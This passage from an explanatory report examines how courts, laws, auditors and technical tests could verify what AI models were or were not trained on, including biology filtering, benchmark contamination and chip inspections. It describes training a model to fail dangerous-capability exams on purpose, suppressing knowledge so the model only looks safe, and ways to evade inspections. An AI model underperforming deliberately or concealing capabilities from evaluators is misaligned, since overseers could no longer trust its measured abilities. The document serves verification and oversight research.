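The same conversations show how redaction can ruin evidence. Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million of them with personal details removed. OpenAI handed them over in December 2025, after using an AI tool to make 19 billion redactions, about 950 per conversation. Judge Stein upheld the order in January 2026, partly because personal details were removed and a protective order was already in place, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. Later that month Judge Wang called the redacted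 conversations "unusable", and OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions a week before the deadline for gathering facts. Web pages in a training set also contain personal details, and removing those details aggressively could delete the passages that an expert needs to compare.

Protective orders depend on people handling documents carefully. One dispute over this in the *Kadrey* litigation involves Fox Corporation, which isn't a party but licenses multimedia content to Meta for AI training. In PayAuthors' *Fox asks the court to shield its AI training license with Meta* (2026), Fox says it had agreed to the release of redacted documents, but Meta mistakenly gave the plaintiffs unredacted ones. These included the licence, drafts and emails about the negotiations. The plaintiffs set the copies aside but declined to destroy them. They argue that the price is relevant to damages because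 it shows what Meta saved by copying their works without paying, and they offer to restrict the documents to lawyers. The court had not ruled when the dispute became public in October 2026.

The leaked documents were about a contract and contained no training data, but similar mistakes could leak a dataset. There will now be a second copy of Midjourney's entire collection, and its protection depends on the studios' lawyers and experts. A leak would harm Midjourney and perhaps the people in the pictures. That risk is smaller in OpenAI's sandbox because the data stay on the company's machines.

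The novelist has to file a plausible lawsuit before she can demand an inspection, and American judges dismiss complaints that offer only speculation. The *Andersen* artists got past this stage because they could plausibly allege that their works were in LAION's public lists. A developer that publishes its sources is therefore easier to sue than one that keeps them secret. If the sources are secret, the novelist can use evidence that would be too weak at trial. For example, a chatbot that recites two paragraphs of her book may have learned them from a fan's website, but the recitation could still make her accusation plausible enough for a judge to order an inspection.

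Someone who doubts a safety claim usually can't use discovery, because only a party to a lawsuit can demand a company's files this way. Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had no legal claim against OpenAI over the filtering of gpt-oss's data. A regulator would need a statute that gives it the power to demand the files.

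## Disclosure laws and shifts in the burden of proof

Disclosure laws require developers to publish information about their training data before anyone sues. The European Union and California both have such a law. Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training.

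### The European summary

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form that developers must fill in. The duty began on August 2, 2025 for new models, and developers have until August 2, 2027 to publish summaries for older ones. It applies to open models too, and to every stage of training. How much a developer must reveal depends on where the data came from:

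| Source of the data | What the developer must publish |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | The name of each large one, with a link if there is one, and a general description of the rest |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether it has any, and whether they are text, images, audio or video |
| Other private datasets | The names of the main ones if they are already publicly known, otherwise a general description |
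| Web pages it scraped itself | The names and behaviour of its crawlers, the dates, a description of the content and a list of the main domains |
| Its own users | Whether it trained on their data, and which products the data came from |
| Output of other AI models | The names of those models, or a description if they are not on the market |
| Anything else, such as books it scanned | A description in words |

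A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3 percent of the public data of the same type that the developer used. The list of domains must include the top 10 percent by amount of content scraped. Small companies can list the top 5 percent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

The Commission set these levels partly to protect trade secrets. It requires little detail about licensed data because the rights holders already know about those deals. Developers don't have to reveal in what proportions they mixed their sources. They report the amount of text only as one of three ranges: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. The small model that Choi and colleagues trained on 8.8 billion tokens would fall in the same range as OLMo 2, which AI2 trained on about 4 trillion.

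The form does address the trick of training a model only on text written by a second model that learned from pirated books. The developer would have to disclose the second model in its summary. If the second model isn't on the market, the developer must also describe that model's training data in general terms, to the extent that rights holders may need this.

### What an author can learn from it

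Suppose a developer trained on Books3 and the novelist's book is in it. At 130,000 tokens per book, the collection's nearly 200,000 books come to about 26 billion tokens. If the developer's public text datasets total 1 trillion tokens, a dataset counts as large only above 30 billion, so the developer could describe Books3 in general terms without naming it. If they total 500 billion, the threshold would be 15 billion and the developer would have to name it. A developer with more public data can therefore leave larger collections unnamed.

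If the developer bought and scanned the novel, as Anthropic did with many printed books, it would have to mention the scanning but not the titles. If it scraped a website where a fan had posted the text, the list might include the site's domain but wouldn't show which pages the developer took. The Commission recommends that developers tell rights holders, on request, whether they scraped a domain that isn't on the list, but developers don't have to answer.

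The summary can still help her if it names a dataset whose contents are public, because she can then search that dataset for her book herself, as the *Andersen* artists could search LAION's lists for their work.

The AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models for the European Commission, has been able to enforce the duty since August 2, 2026. The Commission's *General FAQ* gives the maximum fine as 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The download page, the Commission's *Avis explicatif et modèle pour le résumé public* (2025), still offered the July 2025 form in August 2026. The Office may check whether a developer filled in the form correctly and can demand corrections. According to the Commission's notice, however, the Office will not check whether a developer used particular works.

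Developers must also keep more detailed technical documentation, which the AI Office can request. This documentation covers the type and origin of the data and how the developer obtained and selected them. If the Office compared it with the summary, the Office might notice that a developer had left out a whole category of data. The Office would be much less likely to notice a missing folder of novels, especially if both documents omitted it.

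### California's law and xAI's lawsuit

California's AB 2013 took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires developers of generative AI systems that Californians can use to post what IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, calls a high-level summary of their datasets. According to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, the summary covers the sources and types of data, whether they include intellectual property or personal information, how the developer processed them, and any synthetic data.

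xAI sued California's attorney general three days before the law took effect. Its main argument rests on the Takings Clause of the US Constitution, which forbids the government to take private property without just compensation. As Goodwin (2026), a law firm, explains, xAI says that its datasets are trade secrets and that forcing it to publish information about them takes that property without payment. xAI also argues that the law compels it to speak, in violation of the First Amendment, and that its wording is too vague. Its motion said that the law "hands competitors a roadmap" for developing models like its own, according to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*.

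The law firm Jones Walker points out that OpenAI and Anthropic have published their summaries without suing. If they could comply without giving away secrets, xAI has to explain why its position is different. This is a fair answer to xAI, but it also counts against the law's usefulness, because a novelist is unlikely to learn much from a summary too vague to reveal anything to a rival.

xAI may have a better argument about timing. Jones Walker notes that AB 2013 also applies to systems that developers released before the legislature passed it. Those developers chose their data and spent money on them without knowing that they would have to describe them in public. This argument would not help xAI with future models.

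The case is still undecided. Judge Bernal refused to block the law in March 2026, finding xAI's takings claim too abstract, but he let the suit continue. PPC Land reports that he accepted xAI's right to sue because California had declined to rule out enforcing the law against it. The Knight Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, supports the state in the appeal. It argues in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) that transparency laws can break large companies' monopoly on information about their systems.

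Even if California wins, nobody will routinely check the summaries, because AB 2013 sets up no auditor. A false summary would probably be discovered only through a leak, a state investigation or documents from another lawsuit.

### A subpoena for one owner's works

The TRAIN Act, a bill Senator Peter Welch introduced in the US Congress in July 2025, would let copyright owners, such as authors, ask whether an AI developer had trained on their works. Under the bill, an owner could ask the clerk of any federal district court to issue a *subpoena*, an order to hand over evidence. The developer would have to provide copies of the owner's works that it had used in training, or records "sufficient to identify with certainty" which ones it had used.

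The copyright owner would not need to file a copyright suit first. She would instead submit a proposed subpoena and a sworn declaration of her good-faith belief that the developer trained on her work, according to PPC Land. The Office of Senator Welch (2025) says that the procedure follows an existing one for internet piracy and that developers would have to disclose only material containing the owner's works. According to BillTrack50, she could use the information only to protect her rights, and a court could punish requests made in bad faith.

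This would suit the novelist much better than discovery in a lawsuit. It would also reveal less, because the developer would search its own data and disclose only the matches. But she would have to trust the developer's search. It might look for an exact copy and miss a scan with a few errors, or cover only some of the datasets. If the developer said it had found nothing, she couldn't check. A developer that had committed to its data before training could attach a proof that the book was absent, but the proof would cover only the data in the commitment.

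If the developer ignored the subpoena, a court would presume it had copied the work unless the developer proved otherwise. The bill is far from becoming law. BillTrack50 lists the House version's last action as its referral to the Judiciary Committee on January 22, 2026.

### Presuming that the developer used a work

A French bill would apply such a presumption without first requiring a subpoena. Its only substantive article, as printed in the Assemblée nationale's *Proposition de loi relative à l'instauration d'une présomption d'utilisation des contenus culturels* (2026), would have judges in civil cases presume that a developer had used a protected work once an *indice*, or indication, made this plausible. The indication could come from how the developer built or deployed the system, or from the system's output. The developer could then try to prove that it had not used the work.

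The Senate passed the bill unanimously on April 8, 2026, and a committee of the National Assembly approved it without changes in June. The full Assembly ran out of time to debate it that month (Burnod, *Assemblée nationale*, 2026). On November 18 the committee adopted a compromise amendment (Burnod, *Assemblée nationale / PPL Darcos*, 2026). The Assembly again ran out of time the next day, so the presumption is not yet law (Journal du Net, *La proposition de loi Darcos n'a pas pu être examinée*, 2026).

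A European Parliament report led by the German member Axel Voss also called for a presumption of use. Parliament can use such reports to ask the Commission to propose legislation, but the Commission does not have to do so.

#### The case for a presumption

The developer, not the author, has the evidence. The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, which also advises parliament on bills, accepted this argument in its *Avis sur une proposition de loi* (2026). It found that the presumption would reduce the imbalance between the two sides without violating the constitution or EU law.

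The opinion also lists what could count as an indication: a system's answers, technical expert reports, scientific articles, a developer's public statements, and facts from compulsory disclosure in foreign courts. Documents from an American lawsuit could therefore help an author in Paris. So could the European summary, if it listed the domain of a pirate site that offered her book. A developer that described its sources fully would then be easier to sue than one that disclosed only what the form requires.

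The presumption would establish that the developer used the work, but not that the use was illegal. EU law lets developers copy publicly available works for text and data mining if they have lawful access and the copyright owner has not opted out. A judge would still have to decide whether this exception applied. The novelist's strongest argument might be that the developer took her book from a pirate site, but the presumption wouldn't cover where the copy came from.

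#### The case against it

Alexandre Rudoni, a lawyer at Hogan Lovells Cadwalader, argues in *Présomption d'utilisation* (2026) that the bill would require an impossible proof, because a developer cannot show that a particular work is absent "among billions of parameters". He adds that the bill doesn't say how a developer should try to show this. He also thinks that almost any resemblance between a work and a system's output would trigger the presumption, and he predicts a wave of opportunistic lawsuits.

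A developer that kept its training data can search it for one novel, even though, as Rudoni rightly says, nobody can prove a work's absence from a model's weights. The Conseil d'État notes that a court could appoint an expert to examine the evidence while protecting trade secrets. Convincing the judge that the dataset was complete would be harder. A developer could make a good case if it had committed to the dataset before training and had logs or an attestation linking the data to the weights. A developer that had deleted its data would have almost no way to show this, and the court would probably rely on the presumption to decide whether it had used the book.

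That would give developers a reason to keep better records in future, but the bill would also apply to cases already in progress. A developer that trained its model years ago can't create the missing evidence now. A start-up that built an application on another company's model has a different problem, because it never had the training data. The Conseil d'État answers that the start-up could bring the model's developer into the case, and the bill now lets authors sue either company.

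The presumption's error rate would depend on what judges accept as an indication. If they accepted a positive result from the membership test in the OLMo 2 experiment, a developer that had used 1,000 of 10,000 works would have to disprove 90 false claims. A judge could decide that such a result doesn't make it plausible that a work was used, and the bill has no provision making a resemblance sufficient. But the bill sets no maximum error rate, and the Conseil d'État confirms that one indication can be enough.

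*Amendement N°AC15* (Thevenot, 2026), proposed by a member of the Assembly, would have required several serious and consistent indications instead. This would have protected developers from claims based on one weak test, but an author with a single strong piece of evidence, such as a long recited passage, might not have met the requirement. The version the committee approved in June kept the lower threshold.

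The committee also rejected *Amendement N°AC9* (Bothorel, 2026), which would have exempted developers that meet their transparency duties under Article 53. Such an exemption would reward developers for publishing their summaries. But a developer can fill in the European form correctly without naming any books, so its compliance would not show whether it had used the novelist's book.

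## Safety claims about what a model was not trained on

People who worry about biological weapons want to know what a developer left out. OpenAI's statement that it filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's training data is an exclusion claim about a whole subject. No single document can prove such a claim, whereas the novelist can establish the main fact in her case by showing that the developer used one book. The claim also depends on completeness, because hazardous documents could remain in any folder that nobody filtered.

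Searching for particular texts isn't enough to settle a safety dispute, because a model can learn a procedure just as well from a paraphrased laboratory protocol as from the original, even if the paraphrase infringes nobody's copyright. But one virology paper among hundreds of millions of documents probably makes little difference to what a model can do, whereas one pirated novel can be grounds for a lawsuit. A check that finds only large omissions may therefore be good enough for safety.

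### Dangerous biology

The *Deep Ignorance* experiment shows what a checkable filtering claim could look like. EleutherAI and Britain's AI Security Institute trained several language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens, with and without a filter. The full filter had two stages:

1. A program searched every document for words on a list, which another language model had compiled from 24,453 documents related to biological threats. It kept any document with fewer than two of these words, which was about 92 percent of the pretraining documents.
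2. A small classifier, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, judged the remaining documents and discarded those it scored as dangerous.

The strictest version of the filter skipped the classifier and discarded every document that the word search had flagged, which removed 8.42 percent of the pretraining documents. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computation used for training.

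The researchers chose to remove too much rather than too little, so the strict filter also discarded harmless biology. But it makes the exclusion claim exact, because anyone with the dataset can check whether a document contains two words from a list. A developer could also prove this with a zero-knowledge proof or by running the filter inside trusted hardware. In 2025, Balan and colleagues found that existing systems could not fully verify the step that turns raw data into a training set. The attestation system built on Intel and Nvidia chips has since covered data cleaning, though only in small experiments. Even a perfect proof would not rule out the presence of a protocol written in code names or in a language the list doesn't cover.

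Commercial developers have offered much less. According to EleutherAI, those that mentioned filtering had not explained, as of 2025, how they judged whether it worked. They have one good reason for discretion, because a list of the removed documents would help anyone who wanted to build a weapon find useful material. EleutherAI published its models and filtering code but withheld the documents the filter removed. A developer could still let an auditor examine the list in private.

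#### What a low score means

The researchers measured the effect of the filter with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice exam on biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46 percent, compared with 25 percent for random guessing, so the researchers used two stricter versions. One kept only the 868 questions that three other models had failed to answer correctly when shown only the options. The other hid the options from the model and compared its loss on each possible answer.

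With the options hidden, the filtered models did no better than chance, and their scores on unrelated subjects didn't fall. But the word list and the exam both came from the WMDP project, so the filter was well matched to the test. The result is weaker evidence about dangerous biology the exam doesn't cover.

A developer can also get a low score without filtering anything. The researchers took a model trained on all the data and applied *circuit breaking*, which trains a small set of added weights to scramble the model's internal processing of dangerous text. On the exam, this model looked much like the filtered ones. Other tests told them apart:

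| Test | Trained on filtered data | Trained on everything, then suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | Low score | Slightly lower score |
| Questions with the options hidden | About chance | Slightly higher score |
| Exam after further training on Wikipedia text | No change | Knowledge returns quickly |
| Questions with a passage that contains the answer | Good score | Poor score |

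The exam measures only what a model can produce. The filtered models had never learned the answers, while the suppressed model had learned them but could no longer produce them. Such suppression usually leaves the knowledge in the weights, and a little further training recovers it, even when the training text is unrelated to biology.

A verifier can use this difference by training a copy of the model on ordinary text and repeating the exam. If the score jumps, the model must have learned the biology earlier, and the claim that the developer filtered it out is false or badly overstated. If the score stays low, the claim is more likely to be true, but the developer might have suppressed the knowledge with a better method that withstands this training. EleutherAI cautions that attacks like this set only a lower limit on what a determined attacker could extract. The test requires the model's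 weights, which are public for gpt-oss but not for most commercial models.

An auditor without access to the weights could give the model a passage that contains the answer to a question, then ask the question. A model that still fails has probably been trained to suppress the topic. That wouldn't prove that the developer skipped filtering the training data, because a careful developer might do both. EleutherAI found that the combination resisted most attacks better than filtering alone.

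A high score is also ambiguous. Ryan Greenblatt doubted OpenAI's filter because of gpt-oss's scores, but OpenAI's claim could still be accurate, since a model could keep most of its score if the developer only halved its use of some biology datasets.

#### How much hidden biology would matter

The researchers also tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by training them on 305 million tokens of the relevant biology over about 10,000 steps. This training was still less effective on them than on any model in which the knowledge had been suppressed. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps.

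This suggests that a developer would have to hide a lot of text to undo its own filter, which makes replay more useful here than in a copyright case. With batches of 4 million tokens, 305 million tokens would fill about 76 steps. A verifier who replayed a random 5 percent of the run's steps would have a 98 percent chance of including at least one of those 76, compared with 5 percent for a novel hidden in a single step. But the experiment used fairly weak models, and a more capable one might learn the same biology from far fewer documents.

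Filtering also has limits as a safety measure, even when the developer's claim about it is true. The filtered models answered dangerous questions well when they were given a relevant passage, as a chatbot with a search tool might be. Filtering seems to work for precise facts, which appear in few documents, but not for general tendencies. EleutherAI cites two studies in which models trained without toxic or harmful text were sometimes easier to manipulate than models trained with it. In October 2026, Anthropic researchers showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned, so a model may be unsafe even if the claim about its data is true.

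### Test questions

Developers often support claims about safety or ability with exam scores, but a score means little if the model has memorized the answers. The claim that exam questions did not leak into training is an exclusion claim. It is much more definite than a claim to have excluded material about biology, because the questions are short and their author knows exactly what they are. The developer can search its data for them, although a search for exact text will miss a forum post that discusses a question in other words.

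An outsider has a good test if the exam's author planned for it. Suppose she writes 800 questions, publishes a random half and keeps the others private. If a model gets 80 percent of the public questions right and 70 percent of the private ones, the difference is 10 points, with a standard error of

√(0.8 · 0.2/400 + 0.7 · 0.3/400) ≈ 0.030

or 3 points. A gap of more than three standard errors would rarely arise by chance, and the random division rules out the explanation that the private questions were harder. This test needs only the model's answers. It also catches paraphrased leaks, as long as they raised the score.

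The division must be random, because dataset inference gave false positives on OLMo 2 without a random division. An author who didn't hold back questions could have watermarked the exam before publishing it. A watermark test gives a p-value but usually requires the model's probabilities.

To test a closed model on private questions, the test's author has to send them to the developer's servers, and the developer could then train its next model on them. The author could avoid this problem by running the test in a trusted execution environment or by using each set of questions only once.

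On an exam that tests dangerous knowledge, a developer wants its model to score low rather than high. A developer that had the questions could train its model to get those specific questions wrong. The private half would also expose this, because the model would do better on questions the developer had never seen.

If the two scores are close, the author can rule out a leak that raised the score by much, though with the numbers above, a true advantage of 2 or 3 points could easily go unnoticed. This is still stronger evidence of absence than a membership test normally provides, because the author only needs to know whether the data affected the score, not whether the developer had a copy.

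### Users' conversations

A hospital might pay for a chatbot on the condition that the developer doesn't train on its staff's conversations. These conversations exist only in the hospital's records and the developer's, so if a later model can reproduce what was in them, it didn't learn this from a public source. The novelist has a harder case because her book is on pirate sites and its best lines are quoted in reviews.

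The hospital could exploit this by planting canaries. Its staff could type an invented fact with randomly chosen details into many conversations, and later ask new models about it. A correct answer would be strong evidence that the developer broke its promise, unless the hospital's own records had leaked.

A failure to answer would prove very little, because one hospital's conversations would make up a far smaller share of a commercial training run than the Heritage Pie passages did in the experiments. The developer might also have removed rare names and numbers to protect privacy, which would have removed the canary too.

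The developer's records allow a stronger check because its servers hold the conversations that should be absent from the training data, whereas nobody has a complete list of the dangerous biology that should be absent. An auditor with access to both the conversations and the training data could search the training data for passages from the conversations. Finding none would directly support the exclusion claim, though the usual doubt would remain about whether she had received all the training data.

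She could still miss conversations that the developer had rewritten, or had another model summarize, before training. If the developer had deleted the old conversations, as privacy law may require, she would have nothing to compare. The developer could keep hashes of short passages to make a later search possible, but anyone who obtained the hashes could use them to test guesses about what a patient had said.

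The wording of a promise not to train on users' conversations also matters. A developer could truthfully say that its data contains no conversations even if it trains on users' ratings of answers or on new questions modelled on real ones. The European summary at least puts a statement about user data on public record, which someone can later prove false.

### A rival's outputs

A developer can save a lot of work by training its model on the answers of a better one, though the rival that made that model may forbid this in its terms of service. The practice also matters for safety, because a developer could carefully filter biology out of its web data and then reintroduce it through another model's answers.

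The rival knows what its own model wrote and for which account, so it can look for a customer who sent millions of systematic questions. Finding one would show that someone collected the answers, but not what they did with them.

To connect the answers to a new model, the rival could watermark its own model's answers with a secret key and test the new model for the mark, as TRACE does with published data. But people post chatbots' answers online, and a developer that scraped those pages would end up training on marked answers without having opened an account. If the new model gave the rival's name as its own, that would be ambiguous evidence for the same reason.

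Giving each large customer a different key would help separate the two explanations, since the mark would then point to one account. The rival would have to count every key it tested, because testing 10,000 keys with a false positive rate of one in a thousand should produce about ten matches even if the model had used none of the text.

The accused developer has a harder task. It can't plausibly claim that a recent scrape of the web contains none of the rival's outputs, because nothing reliably distinguishes them from other writing. It can make the narrower claim that it never queried the rival's model to produce training data. Because that claim is about the company's conduct, the relevant evidence is in its payment records, network logs and training scripts. Tests on the developer's own model could contradict the claim but could hardly confirm it.

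### Training runs in another country

All of these claims become harder to check when the developer is in a country that the verifier doesn't trust and can't sue in. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way for governments to check each other's large training runs, modelled partly on nuclear inspections. (Chinchilla is a language model from 2022.) The scheme has three parts:

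1. *Logged snapshots.* At random moments, built-in software on each AI chip copies the part of the model's weights in the chip's memory and stores a hash of it. The developer can't predict the moment, so it can't swap in harmless weights beforehand.
2. *Chip records.* The countries that make advanced chips keep a register of who owns each one. Inspectors visit a random sample, confirm that the chips are where they should be, look for signs of tampering and collect the hashes.
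3. *A jointly trusted computing site.* For every snapshot collected, the developer must account for the training run that produced it. It first hands over only hashes of the data, settings and checkpoints. It then brings the originals to an isolated group of computers that both sides trust. These computers replay parts of the run and check the data against the agreed rules, and the inspectors learn only the results.

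Shavit gives one example of a rule about whether a dataset contains code for exploiting security flaws. Two governments could also agree on a list of terms from dangerous areas of biology and have the site run EleutherAI's search, without either seeing the other's data.

The inspectors need to find only one chip with a snapshot from a forbidden run. Suppose that the run occupies a share *q* of a country's chips, that each chip takes *f* snapshots a day on average, and that inspections are *T* days apart. For a run that lasts that long, a simplified version of Shavit's formula for the number of chips to inspect is

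s ≥ ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q · (1 − e^(−f·T)))

where *p* is the chance of success that the inspectors want. With one snapshot every ten days and inspections every 30 days, a chip in the run has a 95 percent chance of holding at least one snapshot. If the run uses 1 percent of the chips, the inspectors need to examine 242 chips for a 90 percent chance of finding one. The number is about the same whether the country has 100,000 chips or 10 million.

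Shavit estimated that monitoring 10 million chips worldwide for training runs of 10²⁵ calculations would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year. If each inspector did 1,000 a year, this would require 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. Larger runs are easier to find because they use more chips.

Unlike the other methods, this scheme addresses whether a developer has accounted for everything it trains. If a developer secretly trained one model on forbidden data and then used its output to train a second, it would leave snapshots that it couldn't explain. It would have to invent a matching record, avoid every inspection or refuse to cooperate, and Shavit argues that refusing would itself suggest guilt.

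The guarantee covers only large training runs on registered chips. EleutherAI's attempt to teach its models the biology left out of their training data took about 17 hours on two GPUs, while training GPT-3, a 2020 model, would take about 3,600 days on one H100. A state could add dangerous material in a short final stage of training that inspectors would almost certainly miss. Many older chips lack the necessary security features, and some chips would need exemptions because they run other work, such as climate models.

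Shavit presented the scheme as a design with unsolved problems, the main one being how to tell a genuine training record from a forged one. Choi, Shavit and colleagues then developed proof of training data, which solves part of this problem. *Training Witnesses* is poorly suited to hostile states because the developer controls the computer that records the run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) keeps the isolated cluster.

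Shavit assumed that a state could defeat a chip's protections, but expected most such attacks to leave physical damage that inspectors would notice. Some later attacks on trusted hardware tap the connection between a processor and its memory, which may leave less evidence for inspectors to find.

### Outside auditors

Within one country, a simpler arrangement is to let an auditor see the data under a duty of confidentiality. Trade secrecy is a weak objection to this. Unlike someone who can only test the finished model, the auditor can read the filter's code, rerun it, compare the training data with stored conversations, and check the training scripts for folders the company didn't mention.

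An auditor would do better to run her own classifier over the whole dataset and read the highest-scoring documents, because reading a random sample would not be enough. If one document in a thousand were dangerous, reading 3,000 at random would give her a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. But if she found none, a dataset of 500 million documents could still contain nearly 500,000 dangerous ones, about 20 times as many as EleutherAI used when it tried to teach its models the missing biology.

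SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. They signed an accord with President Trump in September and agreed on dates in early December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The promises are voluntary, and no date is set for the auditors to finish. The companies' own minimum standards for safety controls are due on January 31, 2027, a month after the hiring deadline.

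The accord doesn't clearly give these auditors access to training data. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it calls for companies to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including biological, chemical and cybersecurity risks. The outside auditor assesses whether those controls work. If a company counts its data filter as a control, the auditor could reasonably ask to examine the filter and the data that passed through it. If the company relies on refusals and monitoring instead, the auditor could assess them without examining any training data. Claims that a model was not trained on users' conversations or a rival's outputs seem to fall outside the accord.

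The accord also leaves open who may serve as an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that it doesn't define what qualifications auditors need, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Her firm sells this kind of assessment, so it would benefit from stricter rules, but her example is fair. A developer could hire a firm for a narrow review, and customers might mistake its favourable report for approval of the whole system. For training data, the equivalent would be a report that the filter worked correctly on the web pages, with no mention of the scanned books or licensed journals that never went through it.

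Desai wants reports to state their scope and what they left out. An auditor of training data could add a hash of the dataset she examined. A court or regulator that later obtained the data, or an attestation from the training run, could then use the hash to check whether the developer had shown her the same dataset.

An auditor hired by the developer sees only what the developer chooses to show her. The studios suing Midjourney can question a named employee under oath about missing folders, and a judge can punish the company for hiding them. The accord gives an auditor no such power, so she would need a contract that lets her inspect systems without notice, interview engineers in private and publicly report anything the company refused her.
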